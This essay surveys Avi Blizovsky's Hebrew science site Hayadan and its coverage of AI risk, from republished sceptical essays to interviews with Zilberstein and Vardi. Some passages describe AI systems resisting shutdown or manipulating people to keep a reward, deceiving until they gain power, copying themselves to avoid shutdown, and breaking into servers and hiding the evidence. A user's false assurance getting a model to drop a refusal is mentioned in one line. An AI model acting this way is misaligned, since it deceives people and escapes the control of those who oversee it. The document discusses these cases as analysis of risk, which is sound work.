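# Avi Blizovsky and Hayadan's Hebrew coverage of artificial intelligence and its risks

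## Avi Blizovsky and how Hayadan publishes

Avi Blizovsky is an Israeli journalist who founded the Hebrew science news site Hayadan in 1997 and still edits it. The site's name means roughly "the erudite person". Hayadan covers space far more than artificial intelligence, but it has published Hebrew versions of foreign essays on whether AI endangers humanity, and Blizovsky interviews AI researchers, including Israelis who work at American universities. Hayadan also reaches readers through Ynet, a large Israeli news site, by supplying material to its science channel. Many Hebrew Wikipedia articles cite Hayadan as a source, according to *Advocating science and space* (Blizovsky and Inbar, 2015), an abstract for that year's International Astronautical Congress.

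According to Hayadan's about page, Blizovsky has been a journalist since 1983. He covered the environment for a local Haifa newspaper in the 1980s and graduated in economics and management from the Technion, the technical university in Haifa, in 1993. From 1994 to 2000 he was technology and science correspondent in the economic section of the daily *Haaretz*. He then held various posts at People and Computers, an Israeli media group, for twenty years, and since 1999 he has also edited Chiportal, a site about the chip industry. He therefore ran Hayadan alongside other jobs for most of its existence. His economics degree and many years in business and trade journalism may explain why Hayadan carries items on venture capital and chips as well as astronomy.

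His speciality within science, if he has one, is space. In the 2015 abstract, he and Tal Inbar of the Fisher Institute for Air and Space Strategic Studies mention his coverage of the last flight of the space shuttle Columbia and of the Philae probe's landing on a comet. He followed the landing from the European Space Agency's operations centre in Darmstadt.

### Size, awards and editorial line

In 2015 Blizovsky and Inbar reported an archive of over 17,500 articles, with three to five updates a day and 350,000 to 400,000 page views a month from about 150,000 unique users. According to the about page, the site now has over 25,000 articles and has offered its contents in English and Arabic since 2024. All these numbers are the site's own, and the readership figures are more than a decade old.

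The same page lists Blizovsky and two other staff members, a business development manager and a systems developer. Below them it lists prominent writers and one translator. Three people cannot report daily on all of science from scratch, and this shapes much of how Hayadan works.

The about page lists two awards, one of them a "Lifetime Achievement Award" of December 2009 from the Israel Association for Science Communication and the national academy of sciences. Hayadan's own report from that month describes a certificate of appreciation for a unique contribution to popular science, so "lifetime achievement" is either a mistranslation or an exaggeration from memory. The organisers of a conference on science in the media handed out the certificates. Blizovsky was among the recipients, as were Zohar Guri, who edits a science magazine for young people, and Sonia Feldman of the British Council.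 The academy's chief executive, a science reporter from the newspaper *Yedioth Ahronoth* and the organising committee signed the certificates.

The other award, a prize for digital journalism that Google and the Journalists' Association gave him in November 2012, is less in doubt. The Seventh Eye, an Israeli media-watch site, marked the occasion with an interview about science, science denial and journalism, *שיחה על מדע, הכחשת המדע ועיתונות* (2012).

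On its about page, Hayadan promises scientific accuracy whether or not it pleases particular groups, such as climate deniers, and claims that, unlike general news sites, it bases its content on peer-reviewed papers. This is easier to do for a report on a new quasar than for an argument about where AI is heading, for which there is often no study to cite. In October 2026, for example, Blizovsky interviewed Moshe Vardi, an Israeli computer scientist at Rice University in Texas, about AI and society, and published the interview as Blizovsky (2026), in *עתיד הבינה המלאכותית* ("The future of artificial intelligence"). The article ends by citing Alan Turing's 1950 paper on machine intelligence under the heading "The scientific article", with a note that Turing is not the source of Vardi's forecasts. Readers can therefore learn little from the peer-review commitment about the AI articles that matter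 most here, which are largely opinion pieces, interviews and announcements.

### How a text reaches the site

Some articles come from Blizovsky's own reporting. The Vardi piece is one, and its closing note is unusually clear about its source: Blizovsky interviewed Vardi on 4 October 2026, and the forecasts and assessments are Vardi's. Two more interviews followed within weeks. In *פרופ' שלמה זילברשטיין*, published on 26 November, Blizovsky (2026) interviewed the AI researcher Shlomo Zilberstein of the University of Massachusetts Amherst on the sidelines of a conference at Bar-Ilan University. In *מודל בינה מלאכותית תיקן את עצמו והשתפר*, published on 3 December, Blizovsky (2026) interviewed the doctoral student who was first author of a paper on a language model that altered its own weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. He also covers lectures, scientific prize ceremonies and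 debates in the Knesset, Israel's parliament.

Regular contributors write under their own names. The about page lists Assaf Rosenthal for the environment, Moshe Nachmani for chemistry and nanotechnology, Yehiam Sorek for history and Roey Tsezana for futurism. Tsezana has done most of the AI coverage. Hayadan's *artificial intelligence* category includes several of his articles from the summer of 2022, some months before ChatGPT appeared. In one he asked an AI to imagine what new products would look like. In another he warned readers not to trust pictures and documents blindly now that anyone can generate them, and asked them to teach their children the same.

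Foreign arguments about AI risk have reached Hayadan mainly through republished articles. The site takes them from *Scientific American Israel*, the Hebrew edition of the American magazine, and from The Conversation, where academics write for the general public. The writers it has republished include the sceptic Michael Shermer and the computer scientist Nello Cristianini. The byline may name the publisher instead of the writer. For example, Hayadan's AI pages list an article of 4 June 2023 about extinction scenarios as the work of "Science site The Conversation", and the summary beneath attributes the argument to an unnamed AI researcher from the UK.

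Hayadan also publishes texts from institutions and names the institutions as authors. In autumn 2023 it credited Haifa University and Voice of Science, a website of the Israel Science Foundation, which funds research. In April 2024 its AI category listed the Technion and Ben-Gurion University as authors. *האוניברסיטה של החיים* ("The university of life"), published under Voice of Science's name in September 2026, describes how members of an online fitness community combine research findings with their own experience. These bylines are useful to readers because a university has an interest in how its research looks.

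However, Hayadan publishes other official material under Blizovsky's own name. In its archive for October and November 2023, the first weeks of the war that followed the Hamas attack of 7 October, his byline appears on an item about the postponement of the academic year and on a joint appeal to academics abroad from the academy of sciences and two other bodies. In July 2026 it appeared on two Israeli government bodies' announcement of a trial for autonomous medical AI.

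The largest group of articles under his name consists of short summaries of what researchers or a space agency have released about a newly published study, a telescope image or a launch.

Readers have complained about how much of this is second-hand. Under the 2009 award report, one commenter wrote that apart from translations, "and that too with errors", the site offered nothing new. Someone who appears to be Blizovsky replied, conceding the errors, asking for corrections and defending the practice of translating. He wrote that people who read English can scoff, but they are a minority, and everyone else depends on Israeli media that prefer to give them reality television. His defence is fair, and it explains why so much of the site's AI coverage consists of other people's arguments.

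### How much of it is about AI

On 28 July 2026, Blizovsky's author page on Hayadan's English site held 49 items, of which only four were mainly about AI. Sixteen concerned space and astronomy, seven belonged to a series on the history of American science, five dealt with climate, and two or three with archaeology, depending on whether one counts fossils of early humans. One of the AI items described a system that puts protein sequences into words, another a consortium building AI models for biology, and a third the medical trial already mentioned. Only the fourth, on the computer scientist Peter Denning's case that human-level AI may remain out of reach, touched on the future of AI as a whole.

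Earlier pages of the same archive, each with 25 items, have even less on AI. The page for 23 October to 26 November 2023 has one AI item, about an Intel report on jobs. The page for 10 February to 8 March 2024 also has one, about the venture fund OurCrowd's AI investments, compared with twelve on space. The page for 27 March to 2 May 2024, a period that included a total solar eclipse, has none, judging by Hayadan's summaries under Blizovsky's name.

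That makes two items in 75 for the earlier period and four in 49 for the later one. The samples are small, but they and the three interviews from October to December 2026 suggest that Blizovsky has been covering AI more lately. The site's structure dates from when AI was a minor subject. On the older English site, readers reached the AI category through computing and technology, then computing and robotics, then robotics.

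### What his byline does and does not prove

A byline on Hayadan may name the person who posted or adapted an article rather than the person who wrote it. The July 2026 archive lists an article on whether the football World Cup favours democracies under Blizovsky's name, but the summary credits the analysis to a professor, John A. Torres, who had published it on The Conversation. Blizovsky's name is also on an item of 31 December 2023 in Hayadan's AI category, but its warning that algorithms deepen radicalisation and spread racism comes from an academic at Lancaster University.

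Blizovsky does not hide this, since the summaries name the real source. But a reader who searches by author and treats the results as a record of his opinions would conclude that he endorsed calls for caution in May 2023, in an item about a letter backed by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and doubted in July 2026 that human-level AI would ever arrive. These positions are not strictly contradictory, but they are an odd pair, and the bylines do not show that he holds either.

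Blizovsky's choice of what to publish is some evidence of what he finds interesting or newsworthy, but only weak evidence that he agrees with it. Readers can safely attribute a view to him only where he states it himself, rather than quoting or summarizing someone else.

### The English pages

Blizovsky writes in Hebrew, and software translates the site into English. An older about page on Hayadan's English site described it as "automted [sic] translation along with corrections", but errors remain. That page shows both the founding year and the number of articles as "XNUMX". The current about page lists the "Haifa department store newspaper" among Blizovsky's workplaces in the 1980s, probably meaning the local weekly *Kolbo*, whose name is also Hebrew for "department store". Under the award report, a well-wisher's message appears as "My father is number one!" because "Avi" is also Hebrew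 for "my father".

Other errors are harder to spot than these. In the English text of the 2009 certificate, Hayadan "has not yet celebrated a decade of its existence", although it was twelve years old by then. The signatories more likely wrote that it had recently celebrated one, since a common Hebrew idiom for "not long ago" contains the word "not". The English wording also varies. One version of the about page has "news website" where another on Hayadan has "science website", in nearly the same sentence. A quotation from the English site is therefore the output of a translation engine on a particular day, and any claim that depends on exact wording needs the Hebrew text.

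Hayadan's English pages also mistranslate AI risk terms. One gives the title of *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book, as "super understanding", perhaps because the Hebrew *tvuna* can mean intelligence, reason or understanding. A reader who didn't know the book would not recognise this as a technical term. Superintelligence is an AI that exceeds human ability in practically every field. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a less demanding standard, met by an AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. Existential risk from AI is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers and users intend. In the Zilberstein interview, Blizovsky calls it *yishur*, which in everyday Hebrew means straightening or levelling.

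## Articles by other authors on whether AI endangers humanity

Hayadan has republished at least four articles by foreign writers on whether AI endangers humanity. Two date from 2017, one apparently from 2018 and one from June 2023. All four conclude that the danger is remote, exaggerated or unproven, though some of their arguments have held up much better than others.

### Michael Shermer's four reasons for doubt

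Michael Shermer, who publishes the American magazine *Skeptic*, wrote about AI doom in *Scientific American* in March 2017. Hayadan ran a Hebrew translation, dated 9 May 2017, with the approval of *Scientific American*'s Israeli edition. Hayadan's English version, *Does artificial intelligence endanger humanity?* (2017), was translated back from the Hebrew, and "tweeted" became "squeaked" in a reference to Elon Musk. The original, *Apocalypse A.I.* (2017), is on Shermer's site.

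Shermer first sets out the view he rejects. Nick Bostrom imagined an AI designed to make paperclips that uses up its raw materials and then takes whatever atoms are within reach, including those in people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, added that a brain running a million times faster than ours would fit a year of thought into 31 seconds, so people would already have lost by the time they decided to act.

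Shermer's first reason for doubt is that such scenarios depend on a long series of conditions, and the disaster would not happen if any one of them failed. He quotes Alan Winfield, an engineering professor in Bristol, who listed five conditions in 2014: people build an AI equal to a human, the AI comes to fully understand how it works, it improves itself into a superintelligence, it starts to consume resources, and people fail to switch it off. Winfield judged the risk improbable but not impossible.

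The logic is sound, but the result depends on the probability assigned to each condition. Five independent conditions at 50 per cent each give a joint probability of about 3 per cent, while at 80 per cent each they give 33 per cent. The conditions are also not independent. As a reader on Shermer's site remarked, it would be hard to keep a human-level AI from learning how it works, so the first two conditions are really one.

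Other writers divide the argument into different numbers of conditions. El Louadi's *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) checks the same argument against the record of 2023 to 2025 and divides it into three: an intelligence explosion, superintelligence and lethal misalignment. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith used six in a 2022 report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, with probabilities between 40 and 95 per cent. They multiply to about 5 per cent by 2070, an estimate he later raised to more than 10 per cent. Carlsmith takes the danger seriously, so an argument built on a series of conditions can support concern as well as doubt. Winfield himself signed the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the "pause letter" discussed below. He evidently no longer thought the matter could wait, though signing does not show that he had come to expect a catastrophe.

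Shermer's second reason is that AI had developed much more slowly than predicted, which left time to build in checks at each stage. He cites Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google, who asked whether people wouldn't notice and turn the computers off. Of Shermer's arguments, this one has held up worst, because by late 2026 AI systems had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics and wrote most of the code at the leading AI companies.

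The fact about code matters more here because it bears on a reply that Shermer received at the time. In *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously* (2017), Émile P. Torres, who writes on existential risk, answered a companion article by Shermer in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Torres argued that slow progress in other technologies is a poor guide to progress in AI because AI systems, unlike cars, can help to design better versions of themselves.

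Shermer could fairly answer that progress has still come in steps everyone could see. People did notice, and by 5 May 2023 the pause letter had 27,565 signatures. But noticing did not lead anyone to switch anything off, and the leading laboratories went on training stronger models.

The off switch is a harder technical problem than Schmidt's common-sense question implies. Shermer mentions the "big red button" of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The idea comes from a 2016 paper by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, who wanted to keep AI systems from learning to avoid interruption.

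Hayadan's readers disagreed on the same point. A programmer wrote that AI is only software and can always be unplugged. Another reader expected a far more intelligent AI to find the off button and disable it. Someone replied to the programmer that neural networks differ from ordinary software because their developers train them and then see what comes out, which is a good short account of why alignment is difficult. Most of the 40 comments, though, are part of a long argument about replacing brain cells with chips, between two regulars whose names are translated as "Rival" and "Miracles" (in Hebrew probably the ordinary names Yariv and Nissim).

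Third, Shermer objects that doomsday scenarios rest on a false analogy between natural and artificial intelligence. He quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker, who thinks they "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". This objection is right about films with vengeful robots, but it barely weakens Bostrom's argument, because his paperclip machine has no wish to dominate anybody. Torres compares the danger to builders who destroy an ant colony to put up houses, not because they hate ants.

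Torres also quotes a line of Pinker's that Shermer's column omits: "Being smart is not the same as wanting something". Pinker meant this as reassurance, but if intelligence does not determine a machine's goals, it does not guarantee good ones either, and Bostrom's argument starts from that premise. Bostrom thinks most goals lead to trouble because extra resources and freedom from interruption help with almost any goal, whereas Shermer expects engineers to build adequate safeguards in time.

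Pinker's point is harder to apply to language models, because they learn from human writing. In *AI has hacked the operating system of human civilization*, an opinion piece on Ynet's English site, the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari suggests that AI will probably imitate the human prototypes it was trained on. If he is right, the analogy with human drives is less false than it was in 2017.

The weakest of the four reasons is the last, that a computer that "wants" something must have emotions. Shermer takes it from the science writer Michael Chorost, who adds that such a machine would live in a world of rewards and punishments, including ours. But a system can pursue a goal without feeling anything. A chess program scores the positions it can reach and plays the move that leads to the best one. It will defend its king without being afraid of losing it. A paperclip AI would choose its actions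 in the physical world the same way, scoring outcomes by the number of paperclips.

Chorost's rewards and punishments do exist in machine learning, as numbers that developers use to strengthen or weaken particular behaviours in a system. They let people direct the system only as long as people control the numbers and can see what the system is doing.

Shermer ends by citing the zero per cent success rate of apocalyptic predictions. But if a prediction of human extinction had come true, nobody would be left to count it, so we can learn very little from this record.

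### Nearer dangers than superintelligence

Hayadan's *It's not rebellious machines that should worry us*, also from 2017, is about robots that refuse orders. Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz researched such robots at Tufts University and described their work in *Scientific American* early that year. They think superintelligence is the last thing to worry about for now, and that the nearer danger is people who give careless orders or deliberately try to misuse a machine.

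The article describes three imaginary accidents. A distracted owner tells a household robot to pour olive oil while it is still standing by the stove, and it starts a fire. A stranger sends a care robot off to buy pizza while the old woman it looks after sleeps on a park bench. A passenger who is late for work orders his car to speed up on ice.

To prevent such things, the researchers had a robot check five conditions before obeying:

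- It knows how to do the action.
- It is physically able to do it.
- It can do it right now.
- Its social role and its relationship to the speaker oblige it to.
- The action would break no norm or ethical principle, which includes causing needless harm to the robot itself.

The idea comes from linguistics, where "felicity conditions" are the circumstances in which an utterance, such as an order, is appropriate. The fourth condition would deal with the pizza thief, who has no authority over the robot. The fifth would prevent the fire, but only if the robot knew what oil does on a hot stove.

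The researchers tested this on a NAO, a humanoid robot 58 centimetres tall. When told to walk forward at the edge of a table, it refused because its sonar detected no surface ahead. It obeyed after the experimenter promised to catch it. The researchers concede that a malicious person could make the same promise and let the robot fall. Similarly, users can sometimes get a language model to drop a refusal by giving it a false assurance.

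In a second experiment, this time on people, the robot built a tower of cans, said it was proud of it, and then received an order to knock it down. Every participant gave the order when the robot simply obeyed. When it protested, then fell to its knees and sobbed at the third request, 12 of 23 participants let the tower stand. The study was small and the decision trivial, but the result is some evidence against Schmidt's confidence that people would simply turn a machine off.

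The claim that misuse is nearer than superintelligence was reasonable in 2017 and is probably still true, but superintelligence is no less dangerous for being further away. Preventing misuse could also make robots harder to control, because a robot that can refuse a harmful order might also refuse an order to shut down. It would need some way to tell the two apart, and the five conditions contain no exception for shutdown.

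Vasilaki, a computer scientist at the University of Sheffield, reached a similar conclusion about people and machines in *Worried about artificial intelligence taking over the world?*, which Blizovsky translated from The Conversation, apparently in 2018. Vasilaki argues that machine learning finds patterns in large amounts of data for one narrow task, whereas a toddler can learn from watching someone solve a problem once. Vasilaki believes no amount of data would produce an intelligence like ours without a new general technique, and is far more frightened of human greed and human intelligence than of artificial intelligence. One example is a program that assesses engineering applicants and learns that engineers are men because most past students were men.

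The example of bias is still valid, but the forecast has held up poorly, since models trained on very large amounts of data now handle tasks across many fields. One Hayadan reader pointed out at the time that the article describes the limits of current systems but no physical or technological barrier, and that the obstacles seemed to be ones that would cause delay. Another commenter suspected a conflict of interest, and the article discloses that Vasilaki received funding from DeepMind and an Amazon foundation.

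### The two warnings of 2023

In 2023 many AI researchers issued warnings. The pause letter, dated 22 March, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It asked for the pause to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. The letter also asked whether we should develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". Harari signed it, as did Moshe Vardi, whom Blizovsky interviewed three years later.

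Hayadan's *Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak and a thousand experts* reported the letter inaccurately. It attributes six risks to the signatories: autonomous weapons, surveillance, threats to cyber security, unemployment, bias, and the concentration of power. The letter does raise concerns about jobs, propaganda and unelected technology leaders, but it contains nothing about autonomous weapons, surveillance or bias. Hayadan's list omits the letter's question about minds that might replace us, and the article presents the threat to humanity only as Musk's personal opinion. A Hebrew reader would have thought the letter was about familiar social harms, and that one famous signatory held a more extreme view.

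At the end of May, the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and ranks that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most prominent researchers, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

### Cristianini's objection and the replies to it

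Nello Cristianini, professor of artificial intelligence at the University of Bath, replied within days in The Conversation, and Hayadan republished his reply as *If we are going to label artificial intelligence as a cause of extinction*. He respects the signatories and favours reducing any risk, but he objects that extinction is a very specific event that needs a specific explanation, and that neither text provides one. He writes in the English version on Gizmodo, *How Could AI Drive Humanity Extinct?*, that such wording is "bound to create alarm".

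Cristianini notes that the pause letter offers a list of rhetorical questions. The Center for AI Safety's website names eight categories of risk, but apart from weapons he cannot see how any of them would cause human extinction. The centre's main worry about weapons seems to him to be the design of chemical ones, which are already prohibited. Sam Altman, asked twice in the US Senate for his worst case, said only that the industry might do significant harm to the world. Cristianini puts the burden of proof on those who claim that AI threatens humanity, and says that a general sense of alarm gives people nothing to act on.

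Blizovsky edited and illustrated the Hebrew version himself. Where Cristianini says that the extinction statement has 22 words, a bracketed note signed "A.B." adds that it has 18 in Hebrew. The caption credits the illustration to DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator, and the "definitions", presumably the prompt, to Blizovsky. The English page omits a negative, so its list of dangers includes the possibility of humans "being able to govern themselves".

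The first reader to comment described a lone terrorist who hates humanity and uses the knowledge in a language model to develop a biological weapon. The reader wrote that such a project needs collaborators today, but that with an all-knowing model one person could manage it, perhaps an 18-year-old who would otherwise have shot up a school. This scenario meets Cristianini's demand for a concrete route better than anything he quotes. It also exposes a weakness in his remark about chemical weapons, because a legal ban does little to restrain someone who wants everybody dead. But the scenario is incomplete, because lack of knowledge is only one of the obstacles to making a pathogen, and one that killed millions would still fall far short of killing all eight billion people.

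Another reader objected that detailed explanations already existed in English and named Yudkowsky. He is specific about the outcome. Skeptic quotes him from *Time* in March 2023 as expecting that "literally everyone on Earth will die" if somebody builds a superhumanly intelligent AI under present conditions. Cristianini is right that neither text describes a route to extinction, but the pause letter's notes support this reader by citing works that tried to describe one, including Bostrom's book and Carlsmith's report.

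A researcher at RAND, an American policy institute, has since done roughly what Cristianini asked and published the results in Scientific American. One way to cause extinction would be to make a few hundred megatons of very powerful greenhouse gases, less than the mass of plastic that people produce in a year, which would leave humans nowhere to live. The researcher found that none of the ways studied could happen by accident, and that an AI would first have to adopt extinction as its objective. Torres's ant colony implies instead that people could die as a side effect of some other goal. The analysis suggests that extinction is physically possible but very hard to bring about, and it doesn't settle whether an AI would have to intend it.

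One signatory's account supports Cristianini's charge that the statement is vague. The security expert Bruce Schneier signed it and then wrote, in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, "I actually don't think that AI poses a risk to human extinction". He had read the statement as placing AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a risk to take seriously without panic. The Center for AI Safety deliberately kept the statement short to make severe risks easier to discuss and to show how many experts worried about them. Wording that Schneier could sign served those aims well, but his signature is poor evidence that he feared extinction.

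One Hayadan commenter worried that excessive hysteria about AI could slow research that might save patients, and mentioned a mother nearby who was in her last moments.

### Which way the selection leans

The republished articles lean clearly towards scepticism that AI endangers humanity. This judgement is based on four articles, none later than 2023, and one or two essays from the other side would change it.

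The range of available articles does not explain why these four lean as they do. The Conversation, where two of the four came from, also published *Does AI pose an existential risk?*, in which three of five experts said no and two said yes. The article's introduction cites Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance of extinction within three decades. Ynet, Hayadan's partner, published Harari's warning in English.

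A more likely explanation is that publications report warnings as news and run doubts about them as commentary. Hayadan summarised the pause letter in its own report and printed Cristianini's objections at length. Readers did encounter the case for concern, since Shermer gives several paragraphs to Bostrom and Yudkowsky, but mainly through people arguing against it.

They have also seen only one stage of Cristianini's thinking. Donghi (2025), in *La superintelligenza artificiale*, reviews his later Italian book on whether a machine can be more intelligent than a human. The publisher of the English edition, *Superhuman* (2027), says the question is now whether machines can match or surpass us, no longer whether they can be intelligent.

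## Blizovsky's own interviews and reports on AI

The foreign essays that Hayadan republished are mostly sceptical that AI endangers humanity, but the two Israeli researchers whom Blizovsky interviewed in October 2026 do not share that scepticism. Shlomo Zilberstein thinks nobody can count on AI systems' goals to match people's exactly. Moshe Vardi expects AI to change the world far more than the internet did, though he worries mostly about money and people.

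### Shlomo Zilberstein on alignment

Zilberstein studies automated planning, in which a program works out the steps that lead to a goal, and systems in which several such programs interact. In recent years he has also worked on how the abilities of AI systems fit the needs and abilities of their users. Blizovsky spoke to him on 25 October at an international conference on AI and computing at Bar-Ilan University. The headline, "Completely aligned artificial intelligence is a fantasy", came from Zilberstein.

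Zilberstein's example comes from Disney's film *Fantasia*. A sorcerer's apprentice orders a broom to fetch buckets of water, and it goes on fetching them until the house floods. When someone tries to break it, it splits into small brooms that carry on with the work. For Zilberstein this is exactly the alignment problem: "Faithful obedience to instructions won't necessarily give you what you want." The apprentice wanted water and a dry house, but he mentioned only the water. (The Hebrew word for "fantasy" is also the film's Hebrew title, so the headline may be a pun.)

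The example is older than the film and comes from Goethe's poem, where Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, found it, according to a passage quoted in the online post *alignment is proven tractable*. In *AI's 'King Midas' problem* (2026), the Australian AI researcher Toby Walsh names the same difficulty after King Midas, who got the golden touch he asked for and could no longer eat. Walsh describes the danger as a badly thought-out request to a very capable system.

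*On the Ethics of Building AI Responsibly*, a set of Hebrew University slides by Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, presents the broom as a machine-learning problem. Developers build a robot to fill a cauldron and give it a reward of 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 otherwise. If the robot is 99 per cent sure that the cauldron is full, its expected reward is 0.99. Another bucket might make it 99.9 per cent sure and raise the expected reward to 0.999. The gain is tiny, but nothing offsets it, because the reward doesn't depend on the state of the floor. The same is true of every further bucket. A person would have stopped long before, since nobody cares whether a cauldron is 99.9 or 100 per cent full.

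A stop button does not solve the problem. If someone pressed it, the filling would end and the robot would lose its reward, so the robot has a reason to keep people away from the button. If the developers add a large reward for the button being pressed, the robot will press it itself. If they forbid that, it gains by manipulating someone else into pressing it.

According to Blizovsky's summary, Zilberstein concludes that designers should plan in advance for a system whose goals don't match what people want. In the broom's case, they could fit a tap that closes after twenty buckets. This would limit the flood however badly the apprentice had worded the order, and it wouldn't require a complete list of human wishes. The advice is sound for any system, but it is hardest to follow for the most capable ones, because the tap would do little against a system able to open it again. *Inside the growing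 fear that AI could wipe out humanity* (Shulman, 2026), an article in the Israeli daily *Israel Hayom*, reports that models in laboratory tests have already tried to copy themselves to other servers to avoid a shutdown.

The broom doesn't represent today's language models very well, because a chatbot that has learned from human writing can tell that someone who asks for a full cauldron does not want a flood. But a system may know what people want and still do something else. Shulman also reports that in 2026, AI agents inside OpenAI broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, took control of servers and tried to hide the evidence. Their attempt to hide it suggests they had some grasp of what people would object to.

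An opinion article in Scientific American goes further than Zilberstein and argues that no amount of testing can show that a model is aligned. A model might follow a rule of telling humans the truth, or a rule of telling them the truth until a set date, when it gains power over them, and then lying. Both rules produce the same answers before that date, so no test before then can distinguish them. The logic is correct, but it applies equally to a new employee, whose honesty in the first year doesn't prove they will be honest in the second. The argument rules out certainty, and with the word "completely," Zilberstein's headline rules out little more than that. A separate and more useful question is whether developers can make a betrayal unlikely enough.

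Blizovsky's headline stresses the failure, and the practical half of Zilberstein's position appears only in the summary beneath it. Someone who read only the headline could easily conclude that alignment is hopeless and not worth working on.

### Moshe Vardi on the bubble and on people

Vardi studies logic and ways of verifying that software and hardware work correctly. He shared the 2000 Gödel Prize, an award in theoretical computer science, with Pierre Wolper. Blizovsky (2026) published a conversation with Vardi on 14 October. It came about because Vardi had helped expose fabricated scientific academies, and it then widened to include AI.

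Vardi is convinced that AI will change the world profoundly, but he is wary of the technology companies' promises and of predicting what life will be like in ten years. He fears a bubble because the companies are spending enormous sums on infrastructure, and he doubts that they can show a business model that justifies it. He thinks the economic damage could be considerable if the bubble burst, but adds that he is not a business expert and relies partly on the financial press.

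To explain how he can expect both a bubble and a revolution, Vardi cites Amara's law, the observation that people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. His example is the internet, which kept spreading after the dot-com bubble burst and changed commerce, communications and daily life.

The comparison shows that a crash and lasting change can go together. It is weak evidence that AI will have either, because investors have also overrated technologies that never recovered. AI has disappointed its funders before. Peter Denning, a computer scientist whose latest book Blizovsky had covered in July, describes one such boom with Ted Lewis in *Intelligence May Not Be Computable*. They write that money returned to AI in the early 1980s with Japan's Fifth Generation Project, and that the boom ended late in the decade when progress fell short. They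 think a new bust is possible if machines prove unable to reach human-level intelligence. Vardi's bubble could burst even if the technology works, because customers may adopt it more slowly than investors need them to.

Vardi also describes public anger at the technology industry, most visible among residents who oppose data centres in or near their towns. He says the opposition in the United States comes from more than one political camp. He connects it with AI's energy use, cost and environmental effects, and believes developers could build more economical models. He would like companies to say which problems they are trying to solve, and told Blizovsky that he would vote "with twenty fingers" for curing cancer.

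At one conference he attended, delegates from the global South complained that they had too little access to AI, while those from the North worried about using it too much. His Jewish congregation in the United States had asked him to give a sermon on AI that Yom Kippur.

Blizovsky quotes Vardi in his opening paragraph: "The complicated part is us, human beings." Vardi means that incentives, emotional needs and social reactions will decide how AI changes life, and that nobody can infer these from a list of technical abilities. A person's attachment to a virtual companion, for example, depends on the need for company and love as well as on computing power. Vardi thinks science fiction writers often understood this better than computer scientists. Like Zilberstein's broom example, Isaac Asimov's robot stories are in Vardi's view about simple rules colliding with a complicated human world, so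 people who read them only for the three laws of robotics miss the point.

Vardi admits that he once expected drivers to be among the first to lose their jobs to AI and mathematicians among the last. But driverless cars have advanced more slowly than he expected, and doctoral students in mathematical fields now ask him what place they will have. He advises them to be flexible and nimble. His mistakes support his caution about forecasts, but they fit his claim about people less well, because they were mainly about machines. Driving turned out to be harder for AI than he had thought, and mathematics easier.

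Blizovsky makes clear which opinions are Vardi's. He notes that the bubble is Vardi's forecast and that nobody can know when it might burst or how badly, and he calls the story about the two groups of delegates an impression from one meeting. He also writes, without attributing the point to anyone, that the dispute over data centres is more than an abstract argument about robots or the future of humanity, because the promised benefits are broad and distant while residents feel the effects close to home.

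That is as close as the interview comes to existential risk. Vardi signed the pause letter in 2023, but the article mentions neither the letter nor extinction, so readers don't learn whether he would sign it again. Blizovsky may not have asked, or Vardi may have been more concerned with other subjects. The summary, which lists social change, investment, data centres and jobs, fairly describes the article.

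### Peter Denning's case against human-level AI

The July article on Denning reports on a book rather than an interview. Its likely source is an announcement from the book's publisher, Taylor & Francis, titled *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach*, which makes the same claims in much the same terms. Hayadan gives the book's title as *Turing's Error* instead of the publisher's *Turing's Mistake*.

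Denning's argument depends on tacit knowledge, which is what people know but cannot put into words. He lists five kinds: common sense, everyday dealings with other people and the environment, feelings and perceptions, skilled performance, and culture. A violinist, for example, can play beautifully but cannot tell a beginner how to do it. Denning says computers can work only with data and instructions that somebody has encoded in physical form. He argues that machines cannot acquire tacit knowledge because it is hard to encode, and that larger language models will not change this.

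Denning's main historical evidence is Cyc, a project that Douglas Lenat began in the 1980s to write down common sense as a list of facts. After 40 years it had 25 million entries, but in his view they still did not provide the background knowledge an expert needs.

Cyc is good evidence that people cannot write down everything they know. It is much weaker evidence about machine learning, which, as Denning and Lewis explain, does not depend on programmers writing the rules. Nobody can state the rules for recognising a friend's face, but a network can learn to do it from photographs. Denning partly concedes this when he predicts that neural networks will form their own tacit knowledge, which humans will be unable to understand. If machines can learn things that nobody has put into words, the difficulty of articulating human knowledge is not enough to keep them below human level.

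The abilities of AI systems by late 2026 also weaken Denning's case. They had solved famous open problems in mathematics and often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Denning includes intuition, imagination and spontaneous creativity in tacit knowledge, and mathematicians have traditionally relied on all three to decide which approach to a problem is worth trying. Either the systems have acquired something that serves the same purpose, or the work requires less tacit knowledge than he supposes.

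They do not refute it entirely. Mathematics and programming suit machines unusually well because their problems are written in symbols and a computer can check many of the answers. Success in these fields is little evidence that a machine could play the violin or comfort a friend. Denning is probably also right that a robot without a biological body would not know how a musician feels, but AGI is a standard of ability and does not require feeling.

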